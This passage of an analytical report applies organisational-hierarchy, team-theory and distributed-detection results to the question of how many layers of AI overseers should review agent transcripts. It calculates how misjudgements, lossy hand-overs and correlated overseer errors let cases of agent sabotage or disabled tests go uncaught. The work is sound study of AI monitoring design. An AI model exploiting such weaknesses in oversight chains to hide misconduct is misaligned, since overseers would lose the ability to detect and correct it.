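The best item then has to win one comparison in each later round, whichever manager had it at the start. With P = 2^a managers, the number of later rounds is a, so the best item wins overall with probability g(m) × c^a.

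For 64 transcripts and c = 0.9, one manager finds the most serious case 14% of the time. Eight managers find it 47% of the time and 32 managers 53%. Schulte and Grüner proved that doubling the number of managers, which adds one level, never makes the result worse. Rearranging their algebra gives the exact gain in probability:

$$\frac{c^{\,a+1}\,(2c-1)\,\left(1-c^{\,m/2-1}\right)^2}{(1-c)\,m}$$

Since c is above ½, this is positive when managers have more than two items each and zero when they have exactly two. The best reduced tree therefore has P = N/2 managers. In a larger tree, some managers would receive only one transcript and have nothing to compare it to.

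More levels help, even though each is another chance to make a mistake, because they reduce the average number of comparisons a transcript has to win to be chosen. Picking one winner from 64 transcripts takes 63 comparisons in any hierarchy, because each comparison eliminates one transcript, but the hierarchy determines how those comparisons are spread. With one manager, a transcript has to win about 32 of them on average, and one near the top of the pile has to win 63. With 32 managers, every transcript has to win six. Each added level roughly halves the average number of wins needed in the first reading and adds one later. Going from eight managers to 16, for instance, reduces the first-reading average from 4.4 to 2.25 and adds one comparison afterwards.

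The level helps here because it spares the best transcript unnecessary tests. It does not correct mistakes, since a transcript that one manager wrongly drops is never reconsidered.

More levels also reduce the chance of picking the least serious transcript. With c = 0.9, a single manager picks the least serious of the 64 about once in 576 attempts, and 32 managers do so once in a million.

The tree of 32 managers is also the fastest, at seven rounds, so speed and quality don't conflict. Schulte and Grüner found the same when they compared the reduced tree with other designs. A conventional tree with two subordinates per manager needs 2P − 1 managers to match the quality of a reduced tree with P. In a flat hierarchy, where one top manager compares the winners from everyone else, the best number of managers is about √N + 1. For 64 transcripts, that is nine managers, who find the most serious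 case 42% of the time in 16 rounds. A reduced tree of eight managers does better in 11 rounds. According to a later paper, *Speed and quality of collective decision making* (Grüner and Schulte, 2010), for some classes of problem the reduced tree also gives managers the best incentives to make an effort.

Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, had concluded instead that the reduced tree minimises delay but conventional trees minimise error. In his example with eight projects, the reduced tree takes four rounds instead of six, but its expected error is 18% larger. The disagreement seems to come from how he calculates that error. He treats the chosen project as an average of all eight, weighted by each one's chance of selection. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between projects, but a firm that picks one project gets that project, not the average.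 His result is therefore a poor guide to hierarchies that choose one option, though it may hold for those that average estimates.

There are better reasons to be careful with Schulte and Grüner's figures. They point out that managers should find it easier to tell the best item from the worst than to separate two similar ones, so a blatant case of sabotage among 63 harmless transcripts would presumably win far more often than 53% of the time. For AI overseers, however, the assumption of independent errors makes the figures too optimistic. If all 32 managers are copies of one model, and that model accepts a certain agent's excuse, the agent's transcript may lose to any other, however the comparisons are arranged.

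### Errors in hand-over

In Schulte and Grüner's model, managers can misjudge transcripts but always pass on the one they chose. The extension below, in which hand-overs can also fail, was calculated for this report and is not one of their results.

Let f be the probability that a transcript arrives unchanged, and so the share of winning transcripts that survive one link. When a hand-over fails, assume that the receiver gets a less serious case instead and doesn't notice. This is roughly what happens when an overseer's write-up omits the line about the disabled test, so that the agent looks fairly harmless to the receiver.

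In each later round the remaining managers form pairs, with one sender and one receiver. The most serious transcript is equally likely to be with either. If the receiver has it, it crosses no link and only has to win the comparison, which happens with probability c. If the sender has it, it has to survive the hand-over and then win, which happens with probability fc. The average of the two is c(1 + f)/2, and over all the rounds the most serious transcript wins with probability

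$$g(m)\left[\frac{c\,(1+f)}{2}\right]^a$$

The table gives this probability for 64 transcripts and c = 0.9.

| Levels | Managers | Transcripts each | Rounds | f = 1 | f = 0.9 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 33 | 24.5% | 23.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 30.2% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 47.1% | 40.4% | 34.4% | 19.9% |
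| 5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 52.0% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 32 | 2 | 7 | 53.1% | 41.1% | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 64 | 1 | 7 | 53.1% | 39.1% | 28.2% | 9.5% |

With perfect hand-overs, the best depth is six levels (a = 5), tied with seven. It falls to five levels at f = 0.9, four at f = 0.8 and three at f = 0.5. If managers' only errors are in judging transcripts, it is therefore worth adding levels until there are no more transcripts to compare, but failed hand-overs are a reason to stop earlier.

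Speed and quality also conflict again. The fastest tree still takes seven rounds, but the most accurate one takes 11 at f = 0.8 and 18 at f = 0.5.

Choosing a slightly wrong depth makes little difference near the top of each column. At f = 0.8, four and five levels differ by 0.3 percentage points. A flat hierarchy of nine managers does almost as well, at 33%, because every transcript crosses exactly one link, but it needs 16 rounds. The percentages are all rather low because each manager may pass up only one transcript and the company is looking for the single most serious case.

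A simple rule determines when another level is worth adding. Splitting each manager's batch of m transcripts between two managers helps if

$$\frac{c\,(1+f)}{2}\;g\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) > g(m)$$

This condition does not depend on the total number of transcripts. With c = 0.9, splitting batches of 16 is worthwhile if f is above 0.58, batches of eight if f is above 0.81, and batches of four if f is above 0.96. At f = 0.9, managers should therefore have four transcripts each, whether the company has 64 transcripts or a thousand.

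For a given f, the best tree gets deeper as the number of transcripts grows, so f does not set a fixed maximum depth. At f = 0.9, the best tree has five levels for 64 transcripts and nine levels, with 256 managers, for 1,024. At c = 0.9, unreliable hand-overs reduce the tree's depth by a constant number of levels: one at f = 0.9, two at f = 0.8 and three at f = 0.5. The larger tree finds the most serious case only 23% of the time, but one manager reading all 1,024 transcripts would find it less than 1% of the time, because errors over so many comparisons do more damage than a few extra hand-overs.

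Better judgement makes the best tree shallower. If c rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while f stays at 0.9, the best depth for 64 transcripts drops from five levels to three, because a careful reader loses little accuracy by working through a longer pile. If readers made no errors, one level would be the most accurate choice whenever hand-overs lost any information. A developer who upgrades the overseers without improving the reports between them should therefore consider removing a level, if speed allows.

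Bad hand-overs also do less damage in the reduced tree than in a conventional one. All its managers read transcripts, so about half of the time the most serious transcript is already with the receiver. In a conventional tree with two subordinates per manager, the upper ranks read no transcripts, so every transcript has to cross a link at every level. The factor per round is then cf instead of c(1 + f)/2, and a conventional tree with f = 0.9 performs exactly like a reduced tree with f = 0.8. Its best depth is four levels, at which it finds the most serious case 34% of the time, compared with five levels and 42% for a reduced tree with the same f. The conventional tree needs 15 managers, almost as many as the 16 in the reduced tree.

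The calculation assumes that nobody notices a failed hand-over. Suppose instead that the receiver notices that nothing usable has arrived and keeps the transcript they already have. If that transcript is the most serious one, it advances without a comparison, so the factor per round becomes fc + (1 − f)/2. The best depth then changes only at f = 0.8, where five levels are slightly better than four. Noticing the failure would matter far more if the receiver then asked the sender to try again, though this would take extra rounds.

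### Hierarchies that AI agents learned

Radner's trade-off between working in parallel and the effort of combining the results also appears in the training of AI agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. Training rewards the group's joint result under a time limit, which makes parallel work valuable. On 12 benchmarks, the organisations scored about as well as a single agent that produced the same amount of text, but took roughly a third of the time.

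The organisations developed a middle rank during training. In tasks that involved building software, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The chief executive read the lead's working record 25 times as often as the other specialists' records, and looked at the others much less than in teams without a lead. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Groups that coordinated very little or very much scored below average.

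Zarov and colleagues see one departure from Radner, which is that their leads wrote much of the software themselves instead of mainly summarising other agents' work. The leads made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination. But managers in the reduced tree also do first-hand work while taking in results from below, so the departure may be smaller than they suggest. The experiment doesn't provide a value for f, and it would be hard to get one from these teams because any agent can open any teammate's full record instead of relying on a report.

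## A chain in which every level adds its own evidence

In Radner's hierarchies, one manager reads each transcript and the levels above only compare results. Higher levels could instead examine the agent themselves. One overseer might read the transcript, the next rerun the code and a third question the agent, each passing an estimate upwards. Team theory, which Radner developed with the economist Jacob Marschak, helps to decide how long such a chain should be.

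Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) defines an information structure as what each member of a team observes and tells the others. Its value is how much it improves the team's decisions, minus its cost. The theory assumes that team members share a goal, so this section excludes overseers who deliberately hide misconduct and considers only unintentional losses of information.

*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an example in which a team wants to know the current average of two independent quantities. The team can have either one sensor's current reading or older readings from both sensors. The single current reading is better once the pair is older than about 0.35 of the coherence time, which is the time it takes for a reading's weight in a forecast to fall to 37% of its original value.

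They also point out that extra information cannot make a team's best decision worse if the team keeps what it already had, because members can ignore the addition. An overseer with their own evidence therefore loses nothing by also receiving a report from below. Adding a level can still make the chain's decisions worse, because the new top overseer receives only a noisy version of what the previous one knew.

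### The simplest noisy chain

Suppose the overseers are estimating one number, such as how much damage an agent did. Each makes an observation with an independent error of variance 1/h. Precision is the inverse of variance, so one observation has precision h. An overseer whose best estimate has precision p passes it up, and the link adds an independent error of variance t. The estimate arrives with variance 1/p + t, or precision p/(1 + tp). The receiver weights the message and their own observation by their precisions, and the two precisions add up:

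$$p' = \frac{p}{1+tp} + h$$

The same equation describes one person tracking a quantity that drifts between observations. The figures that follow are calculations made here, not published results.

If h and t are both 1, the message from the first overseer arrives with precision ½, and the second overseer's own observation raises this to 1.5. The third level reaches 1.6 and the fourth 1.615. However long the chain becomes, its precision never passes 1.618, so three levels achieve 99% of what is possible. In general, setting p′ equal to p gives the plateau:

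$$p^* = \frac{h+\sqrt{h^2+4h/t}}{2}$$

The table gives the expected squared error at the top of the chain, which is 1/p, when h = 1.

| Variance added per link, t | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
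| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With perfect links (t = 0), n levels have precision nh, so the error falls towards zero as n grows. With t = 0.1, ten levels have a squared error of 0.27 if every overseer adds an observation, and 1.9 if only the first does and the rest are relays.

Reducing t, the noise per link, raises the plateau only slowly. When t is small, the plateau is close to √(h/t), so cutting t by three quarters only doubles the precision of a very long chain. Even with t = 0.01, an endless chain is only as precise as one person who makes about ten and a half observations directly.

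In this model, the fidelity of a link is the share of precision kept after a hand-over, 1/(1 + tp). Unlike Williamson's constant f, it falls as the estimate becomes more precise, because the same added noise removes a larger share of a good estimate's precision. With h = 1 and t = 0.1, the first link keeps 91% of the precision and links near the plateau keep 73%. Precision would also plateau with a constant f, at h/(1 − f).

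Early evidence also loses influence. In a five-level chain with t = 0.1, the top overseer's own observation has 30% of the weight in the final estimate and the first overseer's has 14%. This weighting is right if all the observations are equally good, but it would be a mistake if the first overseer had read the whole transcript and the top one had only glanced at a page.

The calculation also assumes independent errors, which is as optimistic here as it was for Schulte and Grüner's managers. If the observations share an error of variance c, adding levels cannot reduce the squared error below c.

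### When to stop adding levels

When every level adds its own evidence, the squared error levels off, but no depth is best because each new level still reduces the error a little. There is a best depth if a level must reduce the error by some minimum amount to justify the resources it uses. With t = 0.1, the fourth level reduces the squared error by 0.058 and the fifth by 0.027, so if the minimum is 0.03, the chain should stop at four.

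At that cost, the best depth is only six levels even with perfect links, and it is still three with t = 1. Noise matters more when levels cost less. If the cost falls to 0.003, the best depth rises to 18 levels with perfect links and eight with t = 0.1, but only four with t = 1. So cheaper AI overseers are a reason to build deeper chains only if the hand-overs add little noise.

A best depth also appears, without any cost, when higher levels have weaker evidence. A new level improves the estimate only if its own evidence is worth more than the precision lost in the link:

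$$h_{\text{new}} > \frac{t\,p^2}{1+tp}$$

Suppose t = 0.1 and each overseer's observation is half as precise as that of the overseer below, as it might be if more senior overseers had less time per case. The squared error is 1.00 with one level, 0.71 with two and 0.67 with three. It then rises to 0.71 with four and 0.77 with five, so three levels give the smallest error.

If the same four overseers work in the reverse order, from the weakest evidence to the strongest, the error at the top falls from 0.71 to 0.56, because the best observation no longer has to be handed over. A company therefore uses its evidence better if it saves its most thorough investigation for the last level than if it starts with that and ends with a quick look.

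This rule is less reliable for yes-or-no verdicts. *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis's review of how separate sensors should combine their observations, describes a conjecture that the better of two sensors should always make the final decision. A counterexample disproved it by showing that the right order can depend on how likely each answer was to begin with.

Moeller and Krishnamachari describe another reason a wider view can stop being worthwhile. In their model, an agent that looks farther across a network has to wait for the distant readings and use equally old readings of nearby conditions. A delay of τ multiplies the value of a view by e^(−2τ/T), where T is the coherence time. This extends a result from Marschak and Radner's book. If each extra step took a tenth of the coherence time, the delay from each step would reduce the view's value to about 82% of what it was before.

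How far an agent should look depends on the decision. On a ring of 64 agents, the best distance was one step when the right action depended mostly on close neighbours and five steps when it depended on agents farther away. The best distance is limited because the agent gives up a fresh reading to get a wider one. An overseer who can read both a current transcript and an older report does not face this choice.

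### Chains that pass on only a verdict

An overseer may pass on "cheated" or "did not cheat" without saying how strong the evidence was. Engineers have studied this as a row of sensors, each combining its own reading with a one-bit message from the previous sensor. Each message arrives without error, so all the loss comes from reducing the evidence to one bit.

Papastavrou and Athans (1989), in *Distributed Detection by a Large Team of Sensors in Tandem*, work through an example with a biased coin. Applied to oversight, suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely and each overseer's observation points to the truth 80% of the time. When the second overseer's observation contradicts the first overseer's verdict, the two are equally strong evidence, so the second overseer might as well keep the verdict. If everyone does this, they all repeat the first verdict, and a chain of any length is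 wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single overseer.

The overseers can do better by agreeing on different rules. The second reports cheating only if both the message and their own observation point to it, and the third reports cheating if either does. This reduces the error to 15.2%. Continuing to alternate between the strict rule and the lenient one gives 14.4% with five levels. If α is the odds that an observation is right (4 in this example), the error of an endless chain is

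$$\frac{\alpha/2+1}{\alpha^2+\alpha+1}$$

which is 14.3% here. One person who saw nine such observations and went with the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time. As Papastavrou and Athans note, an endless chain of this kind never reduces a single member's error by more than half.

Whether a longer chain can bring the error close to zero depends on how strong an overseer's evidence can be. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the agent cheated divided by its probability if the agent did not. In the coin example, this ratio is always 4 or ¼. Papastavrou and Athans proved that if the ratios stay within fixed limits above zero, a chain passing yes-or-no verdicts has a minimum error above zero, however long it is. If the ratios can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero, the error can approach zero as the chain grows.

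Parts of this theorem come from earlier work on how well a machine with a small memory can learn. Thomas Cover showed in 1969 that the error can vanish when the evidence is unlimited, as did Hellman and Cover's *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970). Hellman and Cover also established the minimum error when every step uses the same rule, and Papastavrou and Athans extended that result to rules that vary along the chain.

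Their informal explanation of the minimum is that the verdict eventually becomes more reliable than any single observation, so later members copy it. The coin example differs slightly, because later observations still reduce the error under the alternating rules. But each pair of added levels closes 84% of the remaining gap to the limit, so levels beyond the first few make a negligible difference.

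When near-conclusive evidence does exist, the chain can have each overseer raise an alarm only if it finds that evidence or receives an alarm from the level below. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of finding the evidence if the agent cheated and a 0.001% chance if the agent is innocent. The chain then needs 500 independent searches for the same evidence to catch 99.3% of cheating, with false alarms in 0.5% of innocent cases.

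Papastavrou and Athans found that when each overseer in a chain tries to make its own verdict as accurate as possible, the chain's error approaches zero for all starting probabilities of guilt only if near-conclusive evidence is possible for both guilt and innocence. A transcript may contain clear proof of misconduct, but it is hard to imagine a single page proving that none occurred.

Even when the error can reach zero, it falls slowly. In another of their examples, observations follow a bell curve whose centre shifts by one standard deviation if the answer is yes. With both answers equally likely, one overseer is wrong 31% of the time and a chain of ten is wrong about 15% of the time. Someone who saw all ten observations would be wrong 6% of the time. These percentages were calculated for this report.

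### More informative messages

Hellman and Cover's formula shows how much a slightly richer message can help. Let m be the number of different messages an overseer can send, and let γ be the highest possible likelihood ratio divided by the lowest. If both answers are equally likely and every level follows the same rule, the lowest long-run error is

$$P^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{(m-1)/2}+1}$$

In the coin example, γ is 16, so the minimum error is 20% with two possible messages, 5.9% with three and 1.5% with four. Adding a third message, such as "unclear", therefore allows a lower error than adding any number of levels that pass on only yes or no. A chain may need rules with some randomness to approach these minimums, and in general it can get arbitrarily close to them but not reach them.

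If the rules can vary from level to level, the error need not stay above some minimum. Cover's 1969 scheme brought it towards zero using four possible values, and later work reduced the number to three. Papastavrou and Athans expected that this could be adapted to chains of decision makers, using one more possible message than there are possible answers.

All these theorems assume that messages arrive intact. If the last link flips 5% of verdicts, the top overseer in the coin example is wrong at least 5% of the time, even if everyone below has worked out the truth. A more detailed message may also be easier to garble, which would reduce the gain from adding a third option.

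Tsitsiklis concluded that large groups usually do better when everyone reports to one central decision maker than when they form a chain. When the observations are independent, the central decision maker's error falls exponentially with the number of reports. With only two observers, however, a chain does at least as well as an arrangement in which both report to a third person who has no evidence of their own. Tsitsiklis suspected that the central arrangement typically becomes better at quite a small number of observers.

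This result depends more on depth than on reporting to a single centre. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008), proved that errors still fall exponentially in a tree with a fixed maximum height, under some technical conditions, but added that this does not seem to hold for a chain. Papastavrou and Athans concluded that a growing organisation should expand more in parallel than in sequence.

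### Layers that save attention

*Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (Libgober, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the best number of layers in a model with no noise in the links. As in team theory, everyone serves the organisation's goal, but headquarters has limited attention. Workers adapt to local conditions, which are more alike for similar tasks, and headquarters has to predict each team's average action.

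Larger teams leave headquarters with fewer averages to predict, but make it harder for workers to adapt. Adding layers can improve this trade-off, because group sizes multiply across layers while the coordination required only adds up. For example, a team of eight reduces the number of units to track by a factor of eight, but each worker has seven teammates to coordinate with. Three layers of groups of two achieve the same reduction with one extra member per layer, or three in total.

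If groups can be as small as the organisation likes, another layer always helps. Libgober gets a finite number by requiring each added layer to combine at least 1 + ε units on average, and notes that a cost per layer could have a similar effect. Let β be the cost of an extra teammate at the bottom, γ the cost of an extra unit at higher layers, and S the share of variation that headquarters leaves unresolved. Before rounding, and with a minimum of one layer, the best number is

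$$\frac{\ln\!\left(\beta S/2\gamma^2\right)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} - 1$$

With β = γ = 0.01 and S = ½, this gives 3.6 layers if each layer must combine at least two units, 6.9 if the minimum is 1.5, and 33 if it is 1.1. The result depends heavily on ε, which Libgober introduces to make depth well defined and does not estimate from real organisations.

The direction of attention's effect is more useful than the number. When headquarters can follow more of what happens below, S falls and fewer layers are worth having. With a minimum group size of two, halving S removes one layer. Libgober considers this consistent with Babina and colleagues' finding that investment in AI is associated with flatter firms. A manager with better tools for following agents' work might need fewer levels of overseers.

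But AI can also have the opposite effect. Libgober finds that when an organisation can simplify its environment more easily, it simplifies the largest sources of variation most. The variation that headquarters ignores then becomes relatively more important, which favours larger teams.

The model is a poor guide to catching rare misconduct because headquarters tries to predict only each team's average action. If seven agents behave well and one sabotages the code, an accurate estimate of their average behaviour may not reveal the sabotage.

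## Trees that outvote noise with redundant judges

In a chain, a finding has only one path up, so a single bad link can lose it. A tree has many paths, and their number multiplies with each level. If that number grows faster than each path loses information, a deep tree might work well despite noisy links, depending on how judges combine the reports where paths meet.

### Copying down a tree

Stauffer and de Oliveira, in *Optimization of hierarchical structures of information flow* (2006), imagine a hospital whose leading expert has to get advice on treatment to the nurses. The expert talks to b subordinates, each of them talks to b more, and so on over L links. Each link keeps a share e^(−x) of the information it receives, which is the fidelity f. The bottom rank has b^L people, and the information reaching them adds up to

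$$b^L e^{-xL} = (bf)^L$$

As the tree gets deeper, this total grows without limit if x is below ln b and shrinks to zero if x is above it. With a span of 3, the threshold is a loss of two thirds per link. The condition for growth is the same as fb > 1 in Williamson's model, and here too it doesn't determine a best depth by itself.

There is a best depth if each link removes a fixed share x of the original information, rather than a share of what is left. With a span of b, the total over L links is then b^L(1 − xL), which is largest near L = 1/x − 1/ln b. For x = 0.1 and b = 8, that is 9.5 links. But at that rate of loss no information survives ten links, so the answer follows largely from the assumption.

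A cost per person also limits the depth, as wages did for Williamson. Stauffer and de Oliveira simulated this on irregular networks, where newcomers mostly attach to bosses who already have many contacts. With a cost of 0.01 per person, the net benefit peaked at about five layers. The best depth depends heavily on the loss rate. In a regular tree with a span of 8 and the same cost, it is five links if f is 0.45 and 42 if f is 0.9.

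If the number of people is fixed, the best arrangement is for the expert to talk to everyone directly. *Communication and optimal hierarchical networks* (Guimerà, Arenas and Díaz-Guilera) reaches a similar conclusion about congestion. In its model, the number of messages a hierarchy can handle before it jams depends on the span and hardly at all on the number of levels. The flattest hierarchy has the most capacity, and taller ones make sense only because maintaining connections takes resources.

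Stauffer and de Oliveira doubted that such simple models were suitable for organising hospitals or other social organisations. The more specific problem for oversight is that their total counts information reaching many nurses, who can each help different patients, but having thousands of colleagues doesn't make any one nurse better informed. A manager who wants one correct verdict needs the separate reports combined so that they correct one another's errors.

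### Voting up a tree

Suppose three overseers independently read the same transcript, and each reaches the wrong verdict with probability q. A fourth overseer takes the majority of the three but passes on the opposite verdict with probability ε. The majority is wrong if exactly two of the three are wrong, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), or if all three are, which has probability q³. These add up to 3q² − 2q³, so the fourth overseer's verdict is wrong with probability

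$$q' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

The factor 1 − 2ε is the fidelity f, as in the plain chain of verdicts.

John von Neumann derived this formula in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), a paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He then repeated the vote, so that three groups of three readers each produce a majority verdict, another overseer takes the majority of those three verdicts, and so on. The table shows the error rate at the top of the tree when each reader is wrong 20% of the time.

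| Levels | Readers at the bottom | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 11.2% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 4.4% | 10.0% | 17.1% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 1.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 81 | 1.1% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 243 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 15.2% | 26.7% | 37.2% |
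| Limit | | 1.0% | 5.9% | 14.6% | 31.1% | 50.0% |

At ε = 0.05, six levels of voting reduce the error from 20% to about 6%. A plain chain with the same five links would raise it to 32%. If ε is below 1/6 and the readers are right more than half the time, the error approaches a plateau:

$$q^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{1-6\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}\right)$$

Another round of voting helps only if the error is still above this plateau. At ε = 0.15 the plateau is 31%, so readers who are wrong 20% of the time do better without any vote. The best depth in that column is one level, even though ε is below 1/6.

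When ε is above 1/6, the error climbs towards 50% from any starting point. The reason is easiest to see when the readers are barely better than a coin toss. A vote among three multiplies their advantage by 1.5, and the overseer who reports the result multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) exceeds 1, which requires ε below 1/6, or f above two thirds.

Von Neumann did not settle whether a better rule than a majority vote could get past this limit. His proof that unreliable parts can carry out any computation worked only for ε below 0.0073. According to Unger (2007), *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Hajek and Weller later proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for trees of three-input components, whatever rule the components follow, and Evans and Schulman found the threshold for every odd number of inputs. Unger proved that the threshold for two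 inputs is only about 8.9%.

Majority votes with more voters tolerate more noise. A formula in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a noise limit of 16.7% for three voters, 23.3% for five and 29.7% for nine, and the limit approaches 50% as the number of voters grows.

### The price of repeated votes

With spans of three, n levels of voting need 3^(n−1) readers for every transcript. Von Neumann called his version of this construction impractical because the number of parts roughly triples with each step. METR's investigation cost 300 dollars per transcript, and at that rate the 243 readings needed for six levels would cost about 73,000 dollars. The sixth level, which triples the number of readers from 81, lowers the error by only 0.4 percentage points at ε = 0.05.

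Most of this depth is unnecessary if one overseer can take in more than three verdicts. At ε = 0.05, nine readers reporting to one overseer produce an error of 6.8%, compared with 10.0% when the same nine vote in threes over two rounds. Five readers reporting to one overseer do about as well as nine voting in threes. If the verdicts are yes or no, ordinary software can count them almost without error, and two levels are enough. Repeated rounds of voting make more sense when someone has to interpret long written reports before comparing them, since that limits how many reports one overseer can handle.

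A single overseer at the top also limits how low the error can go. Von Neumann pointed out that a result can never be more reliable than the last component to handle it, so at ε = 0.05 no number of readers gets the error below 5%. His remedy was to replace the single signal with a bundle of signals. At each stage he shuffled the bundle, took majorities of three, and produced a new bundle of the same size. He read a bundle as "yes" only if nearly all its lines were "yes". With a large enough bundle and a low enough ε, the chance of a wrong result becomes as small as one likes.

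For oversight, this would mean giving the manager a final panel's separate verdicts instead of one overseer's summary. It would also stop the cost from tripling at each level. But the extra levels would mainly preserve a verdict that the first large vote had already made reliable, so they would need some other justification.

### One reading and many copies

A different problem arises when only one overseer reads the transcript and everyone else copies the verdict. Suppose the reader tells b colleagues, each of them tells b more, and every copy flips with probability d. An investigator later sees all the copies at the last level and tries to work out the original verdict. In a very deep tree, this is possible only if

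$$b\,(1-2d)^2 > 1$$

This is the Kesten–Stigum condition. According to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022), it comes from work by Kesten and Stigum in 1966 and is exact for messages with two possible values, but not always for messages with more. The condition allows flip probabilities up to 14.6% with a span of 2, 21.1% with a span of 3 and 32.3% with a span of 8.

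Mossel's *Survey* of information flow on trees gives a proof based on counting. Each copy scores +1 if it matches the original verdict and −1 if it doesn't. After L links there are b^L copies with an average score of (1 − 2d)^L, so their expected total is b^L(1 − 2d)^L. If the copies were unrelated, chance would move the total by about the square root of b^L. The expected total outgrows this chance variation only when b(1 − 2d)² is above 1. Even then the investigator never becomes certain, because a flip in one of the first few copies affects a large part of the tree.

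In terms of fidelity, the condition is bf² > 1, which is stricter than Stauffer and de Oliveira's bf > 1. Their total adds up what each person knows. With a span of 3 and f = 0.5, it grows without limit as the tree gets deeper, even though someone who reads every copy learns almost nothing about the source.

The investigator also has to look at all the copies at once. If overseers instead work back toward the source by taking majorities of three at each level, Mossel's formula requires a flip probability below 1/6 (16.7%), the same limit as in von Neumann's voting. Between 16.7% and 21.1%, the investigator can still learn something about the original verdict from a direct count, but learns nothing from repeated votes in the limit of many levels. Each intermediate verdict doesn't record whether the vote was close. Yuval Peres conjectured that some information is always lost in this way when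 each person can look only a fixed number of levels down and store a fixed number of bits.

Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, contrast broadcasting with von Neumann's problem of computing with faulty components. Von Neumann starts with many perfect copies of a signal and combines them with components that make errors. Broadcasting starts with one original and sends it over faulty links, but the components that combine the copies work perfectly. This difference matters for oversight because copying the first reader's report cannot correct that reader's mistakes. The best depth is therefore one level, as with a chain of relays, and an investigator who can still ask the first reader should do so.

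A tree is an inefficient way to protect a verdict that must pass through many hands. Makur and colleagues show that the layers of a tree must grow exponentially with depth for the original to remain recoverable. If each relay instead receives input from several members of the previous layer, the layers need to grow only with the logarithm of the depth. A panel of modest size could preserve a verdict over many hand-overs if each member read several reports from the previous panel.

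### How many chains a listener needs

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, ask how many separate chains of rumour a listener needs to learn the truth. Each chain starts with its own source. At every step a message survives with probability s, and a surviving message may mutate from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Let M be 1 minus the two mutation probabilities. For chains of T steps, counting the source's own observation as a step, the threshold is

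$$\frac{1}{s^T M^{2T}}$$

As chains lengthen, a listener with many times this number of chains almost certainly learns the truth, and one with a small fraction of it learns almost nothing. If no messages disappear and 5% mutate in each direction at each step, the threshold is about 8 chains for 10 steps, 68 for 20 and 38,000 for 50. If 10% of messages also disappear at each step, the threshold for 20 steps rises to about 560. For a branching network, the corresponding condition is an average span above 1/(sM²), which matches the Kesten–Stigum condition when no messages disappear and both mutations are equally likely.

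These thresholds assume that the listener knows the exact rate of each mutation. Jackson and colleagues proved that if the ratio of the two rates is even slightly uncertain, no number of chains is enough in the limit of long chains. Suppose each step turns 5% of clean verdicts into alarms and 20% of alarms into clean verdicts. After 20 steps, 20.3% of chains report an alarm if the agent is guilty and 19.9% if it is innocent. Hundreds of thousands of chains could reveal this difference. But if the false alarm rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, an innocent agent would also produce alarms in 20.3% of chains. The listener would therefore have to know the error rates to within less than 0.1 percentage points.

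Shorter chains avoid this problem, and Jackson and colleagues calculate how short they need to be for most messages to be true. Let r be the smaller mutation rate divided by the larger. The longest acceptable distance is

$$T^* = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{2} + \ln(1-r)}{\ln M}$$

With the error rates above, T* is 3.4. After four steps, most chains about a guilty agent report that it did nothing wrong, so a manager who follows the majority will be misled however many chains there are. This limit on depth arises when overseers miss misconduct more often than they raise false alarms. If the two errors are equally likely, there is no limit.

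The limit is the depth at which the average message becomes misleading, so the best depth is lower. Jackson and colleagues simulated networks in which people at any distance could be sources and listeners could not tell how far a message had travelled. With mutation rates of 10% and 3% and a survival probability of 20%, T* was 7.5, but a cap of four or five steps gave the best chance that most messages received were true.

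When a platform cannot track how many times a message has been forwarded, Jackson and colleagues suggest limiting how many people each user can forward it to, which reduces the share of messages that have been forwarded many times. WhatsApp introduced a limit of five. A company can record how many hand-overs each report has been through, so it can cap the depth directly, and Jackson and colleagues then see no reason to limit the breadth.

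Relays may also drop one kind of message more often than the other. A listener can then learn from the number of messages that arrive, without reading them. If overseers usually pass on alarms and drop clean verdicts, silence is evidence that the agent behaved well. But in long chains, small uncertainties about the error rates can outweigh this evidence too.

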